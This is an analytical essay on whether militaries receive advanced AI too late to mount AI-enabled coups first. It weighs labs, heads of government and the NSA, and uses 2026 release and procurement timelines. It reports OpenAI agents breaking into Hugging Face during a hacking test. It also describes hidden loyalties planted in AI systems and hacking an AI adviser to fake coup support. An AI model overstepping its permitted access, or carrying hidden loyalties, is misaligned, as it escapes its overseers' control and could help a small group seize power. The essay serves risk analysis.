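# Do armed forces get advanced AI too late to seize power with it first?

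## What is the argument that the military would get decisive AI too late?

A coup d'état is an illegal seizure of state power by a small group, usually people who already hold some command or office. Researchers studying how artificial intelligence might change coups mostly consider two kinds, which differ in who gives the orders.

In a military coup, part of the armed forces takes power on the orders of its officers. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at the Forethought Institute for AI Strategy, told host Daniel Filan how a coup usually unfolds. A senior general sends battalions to occupy key buildings, threatens likely opponents and announces over the radio that he has won. Other units tend to fall in line if they hear nobody contradict him, so a small force can take a country.

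In an executive coup, or self-coup, a sitting head of government fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changes the law to give the office more power, until no check on that power remains. It is often unclear exactly when this happened. Davidson's example was Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020.

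*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought paper by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, cites a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. But coups almost never happen in mature democracies, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Davidson and his colleagues favour the explanation that soldiers in these countries are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. An American general who ordered a march on Congress would have to find thousands of people willing to break the law, each guessing that the others would refuse. Executive coups are also rare, but Davidson is less confident that mature democracies can withstand them, citing the removal of checks and balances in Hungary.

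### What AI would change

So far, anyone seizing power has needed other people to use force and carry out orders, and those people could refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar ask what happens once AI can do those people's jobs. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, cyber offence and other skills useful for taking power, together with robots that could replace infantry. Such systems were far beyond anything that existed when they wrote in April 2025. If the software ran as efficiently as a human brain, they estimate, an AI company could run millions or even billions of copies by 2030. They identify three things that would then raise the risk of a coup.

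One is AI that is openly loyal to a single leader. Militaries design today's weapons software to follow instructions and leave the human operator to judge whether an order is legal. If robots that replace the operator were built the same way, whoever headed the command structure would have an army that does not refuse orders. As commander-in-chief, a president could present this as ordinary military discipline. Davidson told Filan that the design of the American Constitution plainly opposes such an arrangement, but that he was not confident a line-by-line reading would make it illegal.

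AI could also carry a hidden loyalty. A developer would train a system to serve one person while passing every test of lawful behaviour, then use it to build successors with the same loyalty, until one ended up in the army's equipment. Researchers have already built small demonstrations of models that conceal a goal until a trigger appears. Doing this at scale without getting caught would be harder. A company would have to fear that somebody might run a better test on a stored copy of the model five years later, and Davidson thought that for much of the period of fast progress the company might conclude that it would probably get caught.

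The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, where a few people have capabilities that nobody else has. Only a handful of organisations already develop frontier AI. Executives or officials could demand sole use of the newest system, citing security or productivity. Once AI does most AI research, the leading project might also pull far ahead of its rivals.

The three differ in when they begin to matter. Loyalty to one leader and hidden loyalty do damage only after institutions start using AI, while exclusive access can matter on the day a lab finishes training. The four routes by which, according to Forethought, somebody might take power with military AI also differ in timing. The table lists these routes, with the candidates that Forethought or 80,000 Hours suggest for each.

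| Route | What the plotter does | Who could use it | Must the forces already have autonomous weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Gives orders to military AI that obeys one person, lawfully or not | A head of government or a senior officer | Yes |
| Hidden loyalty | Calls on an allegiance that the military's testers missed | Lab leaders, a foreign power, or a faction inside the government or the military | Yes |
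| Hacking | Disables some military systems and takes over others | Whoever holds a large advantage in cyber offence | Yes |
| Secret build-up | Has AI design and make weapons outside the regular forces | A lab executive, a head of government or a senior officer | No |

A coup that uses military AI is not necessarily a coup by the military. In one of Forethought's hypothetical scenarios, the head of a government AI project has secretly made the army's combat robots loyal to him. They surround the White House on his orders, and the generals cannot override those orders. In a *military-first seizure*, by contrast, officers start the seizure on their own initiative, before any AI company, head of government or intelligence service has used AI to take or secure control.

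### The argument from timing

One reason to worry less about the military using advanced AI to seize power first is that it would get the AI too late. A frontier lab, meaning a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI, has a new model before any customer does, including the defence ministry. Field forces, the units that hold weapons and can occupy buildings (as distinct from headquarters, research offices and intelligence agencies), get it later still, once somebody has fitted it to their software, weapons and procedures. On this view, other people would already have determined who holds power by the time a brigade commander could make much use of it.

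No author appears to have defended this argument in print as proof that military officers cannot be the first to seize power with advanced AI. The reconstruction below has four premises, drawn from different parts of the work on AI-enabled coups.

1. AI above some level of capability settles who wins a contest for control of a state, for example by replacing soldiers or defeating other forces' networks. This level is the *decisive capability*.
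2. Frontier labs, heads of government or intelligence services reach it before field forces do.
3. Their lead is longer than their response time.
4. They use that lead in a way that shuts the military out.

The *lead* is how much earlier another actor reaches a given capability than the military does. The *response time* is how long that actor then needs to turn the capability into something that would stop a military bid for power, such as repaired defences on the army's networks or a rival force that officers cannot command. The argument holds only if the lead is longer than the response time, because a military that gets the capability late could still use it to seize power if the actors ahead of it respond too slowly.

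Suppose, using invented figures, that a lab first runs a decisive model in January. The armed forces get a copy nine months later, and field units need another fifteen months before they can fight with it, so the lab has a two-year lead over those units. A president who gets the model four months after the lab has a twenty-month lead. If either of them needs six months to prepare a defence, it will be ready before field commanders can use the model in a plot. Now suppose that a war cuts the fifteen months to three, and that the defence takes eighteen months because officials at first do not believe the lab's warning. The lab's lead is then only one year, so officers have decisive AI for six months before any defence is ready.

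The pace of AI progress affects both the response time and the capability gap that a given delay creates. Researchers at Forethought expect that a single project with automated researchers could put more thinking into military technology in a few months than the rest of the world manages in a decade. If they are right, the response time shrinks and the gap becomes much larger. If progress is slower, the lead is worth less. 80,000 Hours allows that the feedback from AI research into AI progress may fade quickly, that laggards may catch up, and that commercial competition may keep making the newest models available to everyone. An army that buys roughly what everyone else buys would then be held back by little more than its own paperwork and training.

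How reassuring this argument is depends on how those who are ahead would shut officers out, which the last premise leaves open. They could do it lawfully. Forethought recommends several such measures, including requiring several officials to approve orders to autonomous weapons, using AI from more than one developer in those weapons, and having defenders secure critical systems with powerful cyber tools before those tools spread. But a lab chief or president who seized the state himself would also shut officers out, so the timing argument could be sound and the country could still have a coup.

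### The strong form and the weak form

These premises can lead to a strong conclusion, that the delay rules out the military seizing power first, or a weaker one, that the delay makes a military seizure less likely than one by a lab or a head of government.

The strong form of the argument needs all four premises to hold without exception. If officers can win with the AI they already have, it does not matter who has the best model. If the lead is shorter than the time needed to respond, officers can act before the response comes. Even a lab that is years ahead stops nobody if it does nothing, and Forethought gives some reason to expect inaction, since it thinks many people in a position to seize power would do so only if they happened to find themselves with an easy opportunity.

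The claim that others get advanced AI first also has to hold for every part of the military, including those that change faster than field forces. A few officers in a cyber command or a planning staff might have a model long before the infantry does, and the strong form of the argument fails if they can use it to get the infantry to act. Forethought describes such a scenario. The armed forces have not fully automated, but most personnel rely on the same AI adviser for strategic questions. Some high-ranking officials, including the handful of officers cleared to use the most advanced cyber tools, come to believe that the civilian government will fatally weaken the country against a foreign rival. They break into the advice system and have it tell everyone at once that the coup already has broad support. Then they occupy the key government buildings without using robots, and nobody inside the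 military seriously opposes them. The infantry's wait for new weapons doesn't hinder these plotters, because they exploit software that the whole force already uses and clearances that a few of them already hold.

This is only a story. A critic could object that the lab or the president there would have had the same cyber tools earlier and could have used them to secure the advice system. That objection is fair if they did secure it, but it depends on the premises about response time and use as well as the delay.

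The weak form of the argument requires much less than the strong form. AI has to improve the odds of a seizure considerably, but not decide the contest outright, and others have to get that improvement before the military does. They then have the earlier opportunities, and if they take even some of them, the share left for officers falls. How far it falls depends partly on whether the others' lead is longer than the officers' response time, but others can remain more likely than officers to seize power even with a short lead. Unlike the strong form, the weak form also requires an assumption about motive, that lab executives and presidents are at least about as inclined to seize power as officers are. If they are far less inclined, getting the opportunity first matters little.

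The argument also only ranks the three kinds of seizure by likelihood, so a military-first seizure could be the least likely and still be more likely than it was before AI.

### Who holds which part

Forethought's "AI-Enabled Coups" does not make the timing argument, but its analysis provides much of the material for it. It names leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, without ranking them. Of the four routes it describes through military AI, only the secret build-up can begin before the armed forces have deployed autonomous systems. An officer who wants to use any of the other three has to wait for the military to procure and deploy those systems.

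The wait for military deployment protects against a head of government who would command the robots and a developer who might have tampered with them, as well as against officers. But labs and officials at the centre of government can use their exclusive access in the meantime, for example to plan how to get compliant systems adopted. Forethought's researchers also think rapid advances in military technology would put armed forces under intense pressure to deploy, and that a partly automated force could be enough for a coup.

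Davidson came closest to the weak form in his conversation with Filan. He said that AI companies will have exclusive access by default, whereas a head of state would have to intervene quite substantially in the development process to get it. That claim is about whether the lab or the president gets access first, and he did not extend it to generals. The two discussed executive coups and then corporate ones, but the episode has no chapter on military coups, which Davidson called very rare in robust democracies.

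He set officers aside mainly for a historical reason, which has a weakness that he and his co-authors recognise. Military coups are rare in mature democracies because of what soldiers believe about their duty and about one another, so the historical record stops being a reliable guide once automation has replaced enough soldiers. The rarity of past coups is therefore better evidence for the weak form before automation than after it, when officers would have the systems the timing argument is about.

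Filan raised something close to a military-first case. He imagined an admiral who persuades his robot soldiers to be loyal to him instead of the president, and added that a plot would need several such admirals. Davidson agreed that people in the military could do this, but thought those who handle procurement and set up the software were better placed to do it than those who make strategic decisions in real time. If he is right, the danger inside the armed forces comes when a small technical staff decides whom a new system will obey, well before field units have learned to fight with it. The time those units spend training would then add little to the army's delay.

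When pressed, Davidson also put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent, though he called the figure very made up. He reasoned that a small number of companies would probably develop superintelligent systems, under chief executives with few effective checks on them, and that a government could gain a lot of control over how those systems are used if it tried. A coup would then require a couple of further steps, each perhaps 40 per cent likely. Two such steps multiply to 16 per cent. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, since the risks from the lab route and the executive route might add up. He did not include a route led by military officers, so the figure does not estimate how likely a military-first seizure is.

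More recent evidence bears on whether others get advanced AI before the military does, and whether they stay ahead. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos* (2026), by a first-time contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, considers Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos, a model that finds and exploits software flaws on its own, from the public. Anthropic limited access to its own staff, a small set of customers and the partners in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, who use the model to repair their defences. As the timing argument predicts, a private company reached a dangerous capability and then decided who else could have it.

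The post's author draws a less comfortable lesson from the case, that comparable models will probably reach competitors and eventually become freely available, allowing ever smaller groups to cause serious political disruption. Until then, a group planning a coup would plausibly try to pressure, co-opt or infiltrate whichever institution controls access. This is an argument from one case and not a finding, but it challenges the timing argument's assumption that the armed forces must wait for a model to reach them through ordinary channels. Officers with influence over a lab's government contracts, or with friends on its staff, might get access sooner.

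## Who gets the most capable AI first?

The second premise of the timing argument is that labs, heads of government or intelligence services get a decisive capability before field forces do. No AI model has yet decided a fight for control of a state, so the closest available test is who got the strongest models of 2026, and when.

A new model usually reaches people in roughly the same order, though the stages overlap. The researchers who train it use it first, and the lab's managers decide when other staff may. Outside testers, some from governments, then probe it for dangerous abilities. Selected customers and agencies follow, and the public comes last, if the lab releases the model at all. The public may get a weaker version, because labs add safeguards that block dangerous requests before a wide release.

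### Inside the lab

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define *internal deployment* as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to be deployed internally first, and think that companies may keep some of these systems in-house for as long as they are in use.

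Frontier labs may keep their most capable models to themselves, mostly for economic reasons. AI researchers are a lab's scarcest and most valuable workers, so once a model can do part of their work, the lab may gain more by keeping it than by selling it. Stix and colleagues worry that power could then build up inside a company without anyone outside noticing, and that this could eventually disrupt democratic government.

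They made this forecast in April 2025 and stressed how little outsiders know about internal use. Labs also have an obvious reason to sell their best models, since they need customers to pay for their computers. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI sold some of their strongest models within weeks and held others back.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest dates are for Claude Mythos Preview, the hacking-capable model that Anthropic withheld from the public. During training, Anthropic's staff saw signs that it would be unusually capable and worried that it might damage the company's own systems. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, they held a 24-hour review before letting employees use it widely, which they had not done for any earlier model. Staff got an early version on 24 February. On 7 April, 42 days later, Anthropic announced that it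 would share the model with a restricted set of organisations.

Anthropic had the model to itself for only part of that time. According to its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. If "several" means three, the first partners started around 17 March, and Anthropic had sole access for about three weeks after the model went to staff. Outside groups, including government organisations, also tested it for dangers such as cyberattack, weapons development and loss of human control, and Anthropic used their results in its risk assessment. Some of the government testers may have had access before the corporate partners did. But a few Anthropic employees must have used the model before 24 February to train and review it.

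Anthropic then widened access in steps. At the launch it named eleven partner organisations and gave access to more than 40 others that maintain important software. On 2 June it added about 150 more, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Later that month it released a newer model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that block work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, went only to what Anthropic called a small number of trusted partners.

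Outsiders can get more restricted access to a model than the lab has, as well as getting it later. Anthropic's staff have a "helpful only" version of Mythos Preview, with no safeguards, which they use for some evaluations. Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview under terms that allowed only cybersecurity work. A bank that scans its own software with it has the same underlying model as Anthropic, but has promised not to do most of what Anthropic could do with it.

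### GPT-6 Astra and the models that stayed inside

OpenAI published fewer dates for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. On 7 August 2026, the company disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that internal evaluations over the previous few days had shown a large advance in hacking ability. The company could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI told Axios that it was pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

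By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, in evaluations, the model chained together flaws in a hardened browser until it could run commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to get from an ordinary user account to full control. OpenAI planned to give these advanced functions first to a small group of testers, and later to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue access programme. The rollout of the model itself began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

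The first release of Astra came 27 days after OpenAI's first public warning on 7 August. OpenAI could have had sole use of the model for longer than that, because Astra existed before the warning. OpenAI had already paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after an incident in July, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The period of sole use could also have been shorter, because OpenAI did not say when it gave access to outside red-teamers, people who attack a model's safeguards to find weaknesses.

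OpenAI also could not use all of that time freely. It had stopped part of the work on Astra under its own rules, and it did not restart its largest paused training run until 28 August. A lab that uses its lead to make its own model safe to run has less time to prepare a defence against anyone else. An executive planning to seize power might ignore such rules, but would then have to get round the colleagues who enforce them.

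Even after the release, the public did not get what the evaluators had tested. OpenAI measured Astra's exploit-writing with Daybreak Blue access, not in the default version. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI has also had models that no customer ever used. One of them, which the company has not named, played a key role in the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI has since deactivated it, Fortune (2026) reported. According to Fortune, OpenAI did not learn of the attack until a week after it happened. A lab can therefore have a model before anyone else and still not know what the model is doing, which would make it harder for the lab to stop a coup.

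The other case is a mathematics model. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a result from it about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and on 6 October it published 722 of the model's manuscripts. The model was still unreleased at that point, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). OpenAI therefore had the model by September 2026 at the latest, but these dates don't show when its staff started working with it.

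| Model | Earliest dated use inside the lab (2026) | First outside users | Time the lab had it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February | Partners, several weeks before 7 April | Perhaps three weeks, and less than six |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early August, in evaluations | Limited rollout from 3 September; outside red-teamers possibly earlier | About four weeks from the first warning, with the start unknown |
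| OpenAI's unnamed model | July | No customers | Its whole life, as far as is known |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | September | No release by 6 October | Still running in October |

These periods are short by the standards of military procurement, but they run only until the first outsiders got the model. Those outsiders were mostly software companies and testers, so the Pentagon's wait could be much longer.

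### How the government gets in early

Government testers worked on Mythos Preview before its release because Anthropic gave it to them. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed two documents that make early government access a matter of policy. One of them, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, deals mostly with cyber defence (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

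The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified set of tests for hacking ability and a voluntary scheme for AI developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and protects secret government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers who join the scheme can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order explicitly creates no compulsory licence or approval for new models.

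Thirty days could be a long lead. If the scheme had existed in the spring and Anthropic had given the government the full period before the first partners started around 17 March, the government's access would have begun around 15 February, about nine days before Anthropic's own staff got the model. Anthropic would have had to share the model almost as soon as it existed or make its partners wait.

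But thirty days is the maximum, and any developer can decline. The period is also counted back from a planned release, so the order sets no date for access to a model that a lab means to keep for itself. A developer can ask officials whether a model still under development meets the threshold. Stix and colleagues worry most about the models that labs keep for themselves, which would also give a lab leader the longest lead over everyone else.

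Trump signed the second document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on 5 June. It covers the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and sets a policy of making the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff "without delay". Trump gave the Defense Department, which both texts call the Department of War, and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to change how they buy AI. The stated aim was "closing the capability gap between what is available to the public" and what their own workforce had.

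A phrase in the president's June 2026 directive is the best official evidence about who gets advanced AI last. It presupposed that people in national security jobs had worse AI than ordinary members of the public.

| Who | Executive Order 14409 | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| White House | The chief of staff, the National Cyber Director and the science adviser advise on the tests and the access scheme | The science adviser and the national security adviser get written notice when an agency keeps a supplier it would otherwise have to drop |
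| NSA | Its director decides which models are covered, and helps design the tests and the access scheme | Helps willing companies to secure their models, which may include help with vetting staff; helps write test methods for national security AI |
| Other intelligence agencies | No specific role | Faster buying of the newest models from several suppliers; collection of intelligence on foreign AI |
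| Defense Department | Must give priority to defending its own computer systems; joins the testing through the NSA's director | Faster buying of the newest models; updated rules on autonomous weapons within 90 days; training for staff |

Neither text gives the president or his staff a model to use before others. The White House gets advice, reports and influence over suppliers, which matters if a president later wants more. The order puts the intelligence side first, because the NSA's director runs the process for deciding which models it covers. The memorandum does not rank the agencies. It defines the "national security enterprise" to include the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and other bodies, and Trump directed that all of them get advanced models. The Defense Department had already agreed in May with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according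 to the White House's *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum.

The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can switch off, degrade or substantially change an AI system that the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A lab might therefore have signed away its power to stop a military plot by withdrawing its model.

### The NSA and Mythos Preview

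On 19 April 2026, twelve days after the restricted release, Axios's *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, citing two unnamed sources. One of them said use was spreading more widely within the Defense Department. The department had moved in February to cut Anthropic off and calls it a "supply chain risk". It had demanded that the company make Claude available for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic had refused to include mass domestic surveillance and the development of autonomous weapons. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment on the April story, and Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to *US security agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026).

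Later reporting makes Axios's April report that the NSA had Mythos more credible. In June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive hacking operations and that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt the model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. The Pentagon's ban did not apply to the NSA. On 24 June the journalist David DiMolfetta reported that parts of the agency had lost access to the newer Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026). It therefore seems fairly safe to say that the NSA had some version of Mythos by June. The April date depends on Axios's two sources, and Axios could not establish what the agency was doing with the model then. Most other organisations with access were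 using it to look for flaws in their own systems.

It is less clear whether a military command had Mythos Preview at the same time. The most likely candidate is US Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network-defence organisation, because General Joshua Rudd leads both it and the NSA. In May, Rudd set up a joint task force of the two organisations to work out how to run commercial models safely on their most secret networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which summarises a Politico report. A Cyber Command officer was to lead the task force, and the NSA was to provide most of the technical expertise. If the two organisations were still assessing how to do this in May, Cyber Command was probably not running Mythos Preview routinely on those networks in April. It could still have used the model on less secret systems, or received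 results from the NSA. Axios's single source on wider use in the department did not identify a command, and none of these reports mentions a unit with weapons having access to the model.

Civilian agencies did worse than the NSA. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, got full access to Mythos Preview only around 10 June and still had no clear guidance from the White House, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). That was about nine weeks after Anthropic listed Apple and JPMorgan Chase as launch partners, and more than seven weeks after the report about the NSA.

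The president's staff seem to have been behind as well, at least at first. On 17 April, two days before the Axios story, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, to discuss how the government should use Mythos. Axios's sources expected the next steps to concern departments other than the Pentagon. So the White House was still discussing terms of access when the NSA was reportedly already using the model. By late June, however, the White House could take a Mythos model away from parts of the NSA, so a president can decide who gets early access without being an early user.

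In early June, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, expressed concern about the "cyber weapons" that AI companies were releasing, such as Mythos, and said the companies had a responsibility to be careful with them (Stassis 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). His appeal to their sense of responsibility suggests that the companies had more control over the release than his department did.

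### How far the order holds

Because of secrecy, the dates above could be wrong in either direction. A lab's lead is longer than they suggest if it runs a strong model privately for a year, and shorter if a secret contract puts a model on a military network early. Anthropic publicly named only a dozen of the organisations in its programme, itself included, and according to Axios's source the NSA was among those it had not named. The tests under the June order are classified, and NSPM-11 provides for a classified annex. In August the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies had joined the testing programme (DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Leaks usually show only that an agency had a model by a certain day, and the agency may have had it for weeks already.

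The best-supported part of the premise is that the labs get the most capable AI first. Anthropic and OpenAI built the models and had them before anyone else, including any undisclosed customers. That could change if a government took over a lab or built frontier models itself. Stix and colleagues note that possibility without exploring it, and Davidson's point still stands that a head of state would have to intervene heavily to get exclusive access. The June order is a mild intervention of this kind. If the scheme became compulsory and covered internal models, government testers could be using a new model within days of the lab's staff, and the NSA's director, a serving general, would be one of the officials with the most influence over the scheme.

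The middle of the order is much less certain. I would not put heads of government second on this evidence, because corporate partners, testers and probably the NSA all used Mythos Preview before the White House had settled its policy. An intelligence agency's early access also doesn't clearly show that the military gets access later when the agency is part of the Defense Department.

The premise holds for a military group if any one of the three rival groups gets advanced AI before it does. It therefore holds for an infantry brigade, which has no reported access to Mythos Preview, because the labs are ahead of it. The premise is weaker for a small group of officers at the NSA. Anthropic's staff got the model on 24 February and the agency was reportedly using it by 19 April, so the lab's head start over those officers was about 54 days at most.

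## How long do armed forces wait for each new model?

Most of the American armed forces, unlike the NSA with Mythos Preview, get a new AI model only after the Defense Department signs a contract, builds a separate copy of the model on government systems and tests that copy for security. The *access delay* is the time between a model's first use in its lab and the day military users can log in to it.

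The access delay depends partly on the network. The Pentagon ranks its cloud systems by "Impact Level". Level 5 holds controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Level 6 holds secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Classified networks have no connection to the public internet, so a company has to install its model inside them instead of serving it from its usual data centres.

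### Delays since 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public in March 2023, and Microsoft put a copy on an isolated top-secret cloud for American intelligence agencies fourteen months later, in May 2024. The wait for Claude was shorter, at about five months. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and its models reached classified defence networks that November through Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the military. Both figures are approximate, because companies tend to announce that a model is on a classified cloud without saying when the first cleared person used it.

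In DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026), former Pentagon policy adviser Lauren Kahn called Anthropic the first company on the "high side", meaning the classified networks. Her statement is consistent with Microsoft's earlier service if she meant the Pentagon's own work, not the intelligence agencies'.

Ordinary soldiers and office staff waited longer. Some had chatbots that the military ran itself. About 700,000 people used NIPRGPT for unclassified work before the Department of War shut it down at the end of 2025, and CamoGPT could process secret data, according to SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*. On 9 December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a portal meant for all of its more than three million soldiers, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the only model on it at first. The department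 certified the portal for Level 5, so nobody could put classified material into it. ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, military versions of OpenAI's and xAI's models, joined Gemini on 31 August 2026, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

| Model | Public release | First classified access | First access for the wider force | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
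| GPT-4 | March 2023 | May 2024, for intelligence agencies | No launch for the whole department | About 14 months to classified access |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | November 2024, through Palantir | None, because a contract dispute ended the plan | About 5 months to classified access |
| Gemini for Government | Version unclear | No published date | 9 December 2025 | Unknown |
| ChatGPT Mil | Version unclear | Between March and early September 2026 | 31 August 2026 | Unknown from release; nearly 7 months from announcement to launch |
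| Grok for Government | Version unclear | By early September 2026 | 31 August 2026 | Unknown from release; just over 8 months from agreement to launch |

Nobody outside the department can work out the delay for the last three products, because a product that arrives late can still contain a new model. The Department of War did not say which version of ChatGPT it had installed. Its Grok announcement listed reasoning modes and workspaces but no version number, judging by the summary in MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. If ChatGPT Mil ran a model that OpenAI had released in August, its users were only weeks behind the public. If it ran GPT-5.4, they were at least two months behind, since that model had reached federal users through Amazon's government cloud by June, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon’s GenAI.mil platform*. In either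 case, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra three days after ChatGPT Mil opened, so the portal's users soon fell a generation behind unless the department updated the model.

The two delays that can be calculated, fourteen months and five months, do not show that the wait is shrinking, because they involve different companies, networks and customers. Both are also shorter than the true access delay, because they are measured from public release and not from when the lab first used the model.

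### The thirty-day rule

In a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, set a target of deploying the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release (Department of War, 2026). He told senior commanders that the department could not keep working with models that were "months or years old", and ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs GenAI.mil, to agree a delivery schedule with AI companies that would meet the target. Deployment within 30 days was to be "a primary procurement criterion" for future purchases.

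Hegseth also targeted the procedures that cause delay. Before a system can run on a military network, an official normally has to formally accept its security risks by granting it an authorisation to operate. He listed these authorisations among the "blockers" to be eliminated, along with testing, certification, contracting and hiring rules. A new Barrier Removal Board would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by law. Officials who refused the AI office's requests for data would have to justify the refusal within seven days. Programme managers would have to build their systems in modules, so that they could replace one AI component without rebuilding the rest.

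He wrote that the department had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably a model does what its operators intend.

The rule's 30-day period starts only when a company releases a model to the public, so the rule set no date by which soldiers should have had Mythos Preview or any other model that a lab withholds. Even if the department met the target every time, it would get models 30 days after the public and an unknown time after the labs.

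The memorandum also made its own goal harder to reach. Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, and he wanted models free of company policies that might limit lawful military uses. A lab that rejects these terms cannot supply its newest model at all, let alone within 30 days. Anthropic, which was already supplying the military's classified networks, refused to sign.

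### ChatGPT and Grok arrive late

The Pentagon dates Grok's launch on its portal to 31 August 2026, more than eight months after its deal with xAI. Its leaders had promised the model for "early 2026", according to a news report on the website of JTNC, a military networking office. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in February that the department had already added Grok to the portal three days before Christmas, but that was probably the date of the agreement, not the launch. In August, Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reported that officials had signed with xAI the previous December but had not announced a deployment since.

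The record for ChatGPT is clearer. The department announced on 9 February that it would add the model, without giving a date, and work on the military version began that month. In mid-June, an OpenAI official expected it to open in "early July", as Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*. It opened about eight weeks later than the official expected, and 203 days after the announcement. Before the announcement, Hegseth had told the department to treat such delays as if it were at war.

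Security work accounts for part of the wait. A defence official told Nextgov that controlled information could not go into a commercial model, so engineers had to build the military version in a separate environment. A former official who had worked on such tests called the process "arduous". Staff have to find computing power, track users and their security conditions, assemble the data the model will use and anticipate what people will ask it. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the department's networks, builds the environment, and the NSA looks for ways attackers might get in or the model might get out.

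Neither Nextgov's account nor the department's launch announcement mentions the Barrier Removal Board. The board may have had no say, or it may have decided not to skip these tests.

A defender of the rule could reasonably reply that it is too early to judge. The department only has to build the environment for ChatGPT once, so a later version might need only a fraction of the time. OpenAI's partnership with the department also dates from 2025, before speed of delivery became a criterion. This defence can be tested by how long the portal takes to get the models that OpenAI and xAI release after August 2026. Under the rule, a version of Astra should have been available to military users by early October or soon after. Outsiders could check this only if the department started naming the versions it installs.

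Some of the delay is also useful, because the tests that hold a model back are the department's main chance to catch a hidden loyalty. If the board waives those tests to meet a 30-day target, officers get the model sooner but are more vulnerable to a lab leader who has planted a hidden loyalty in it. A shorter delay weakens the argument that the military cannot move first, but it also makes it somewhat easier for someone else to seize power.

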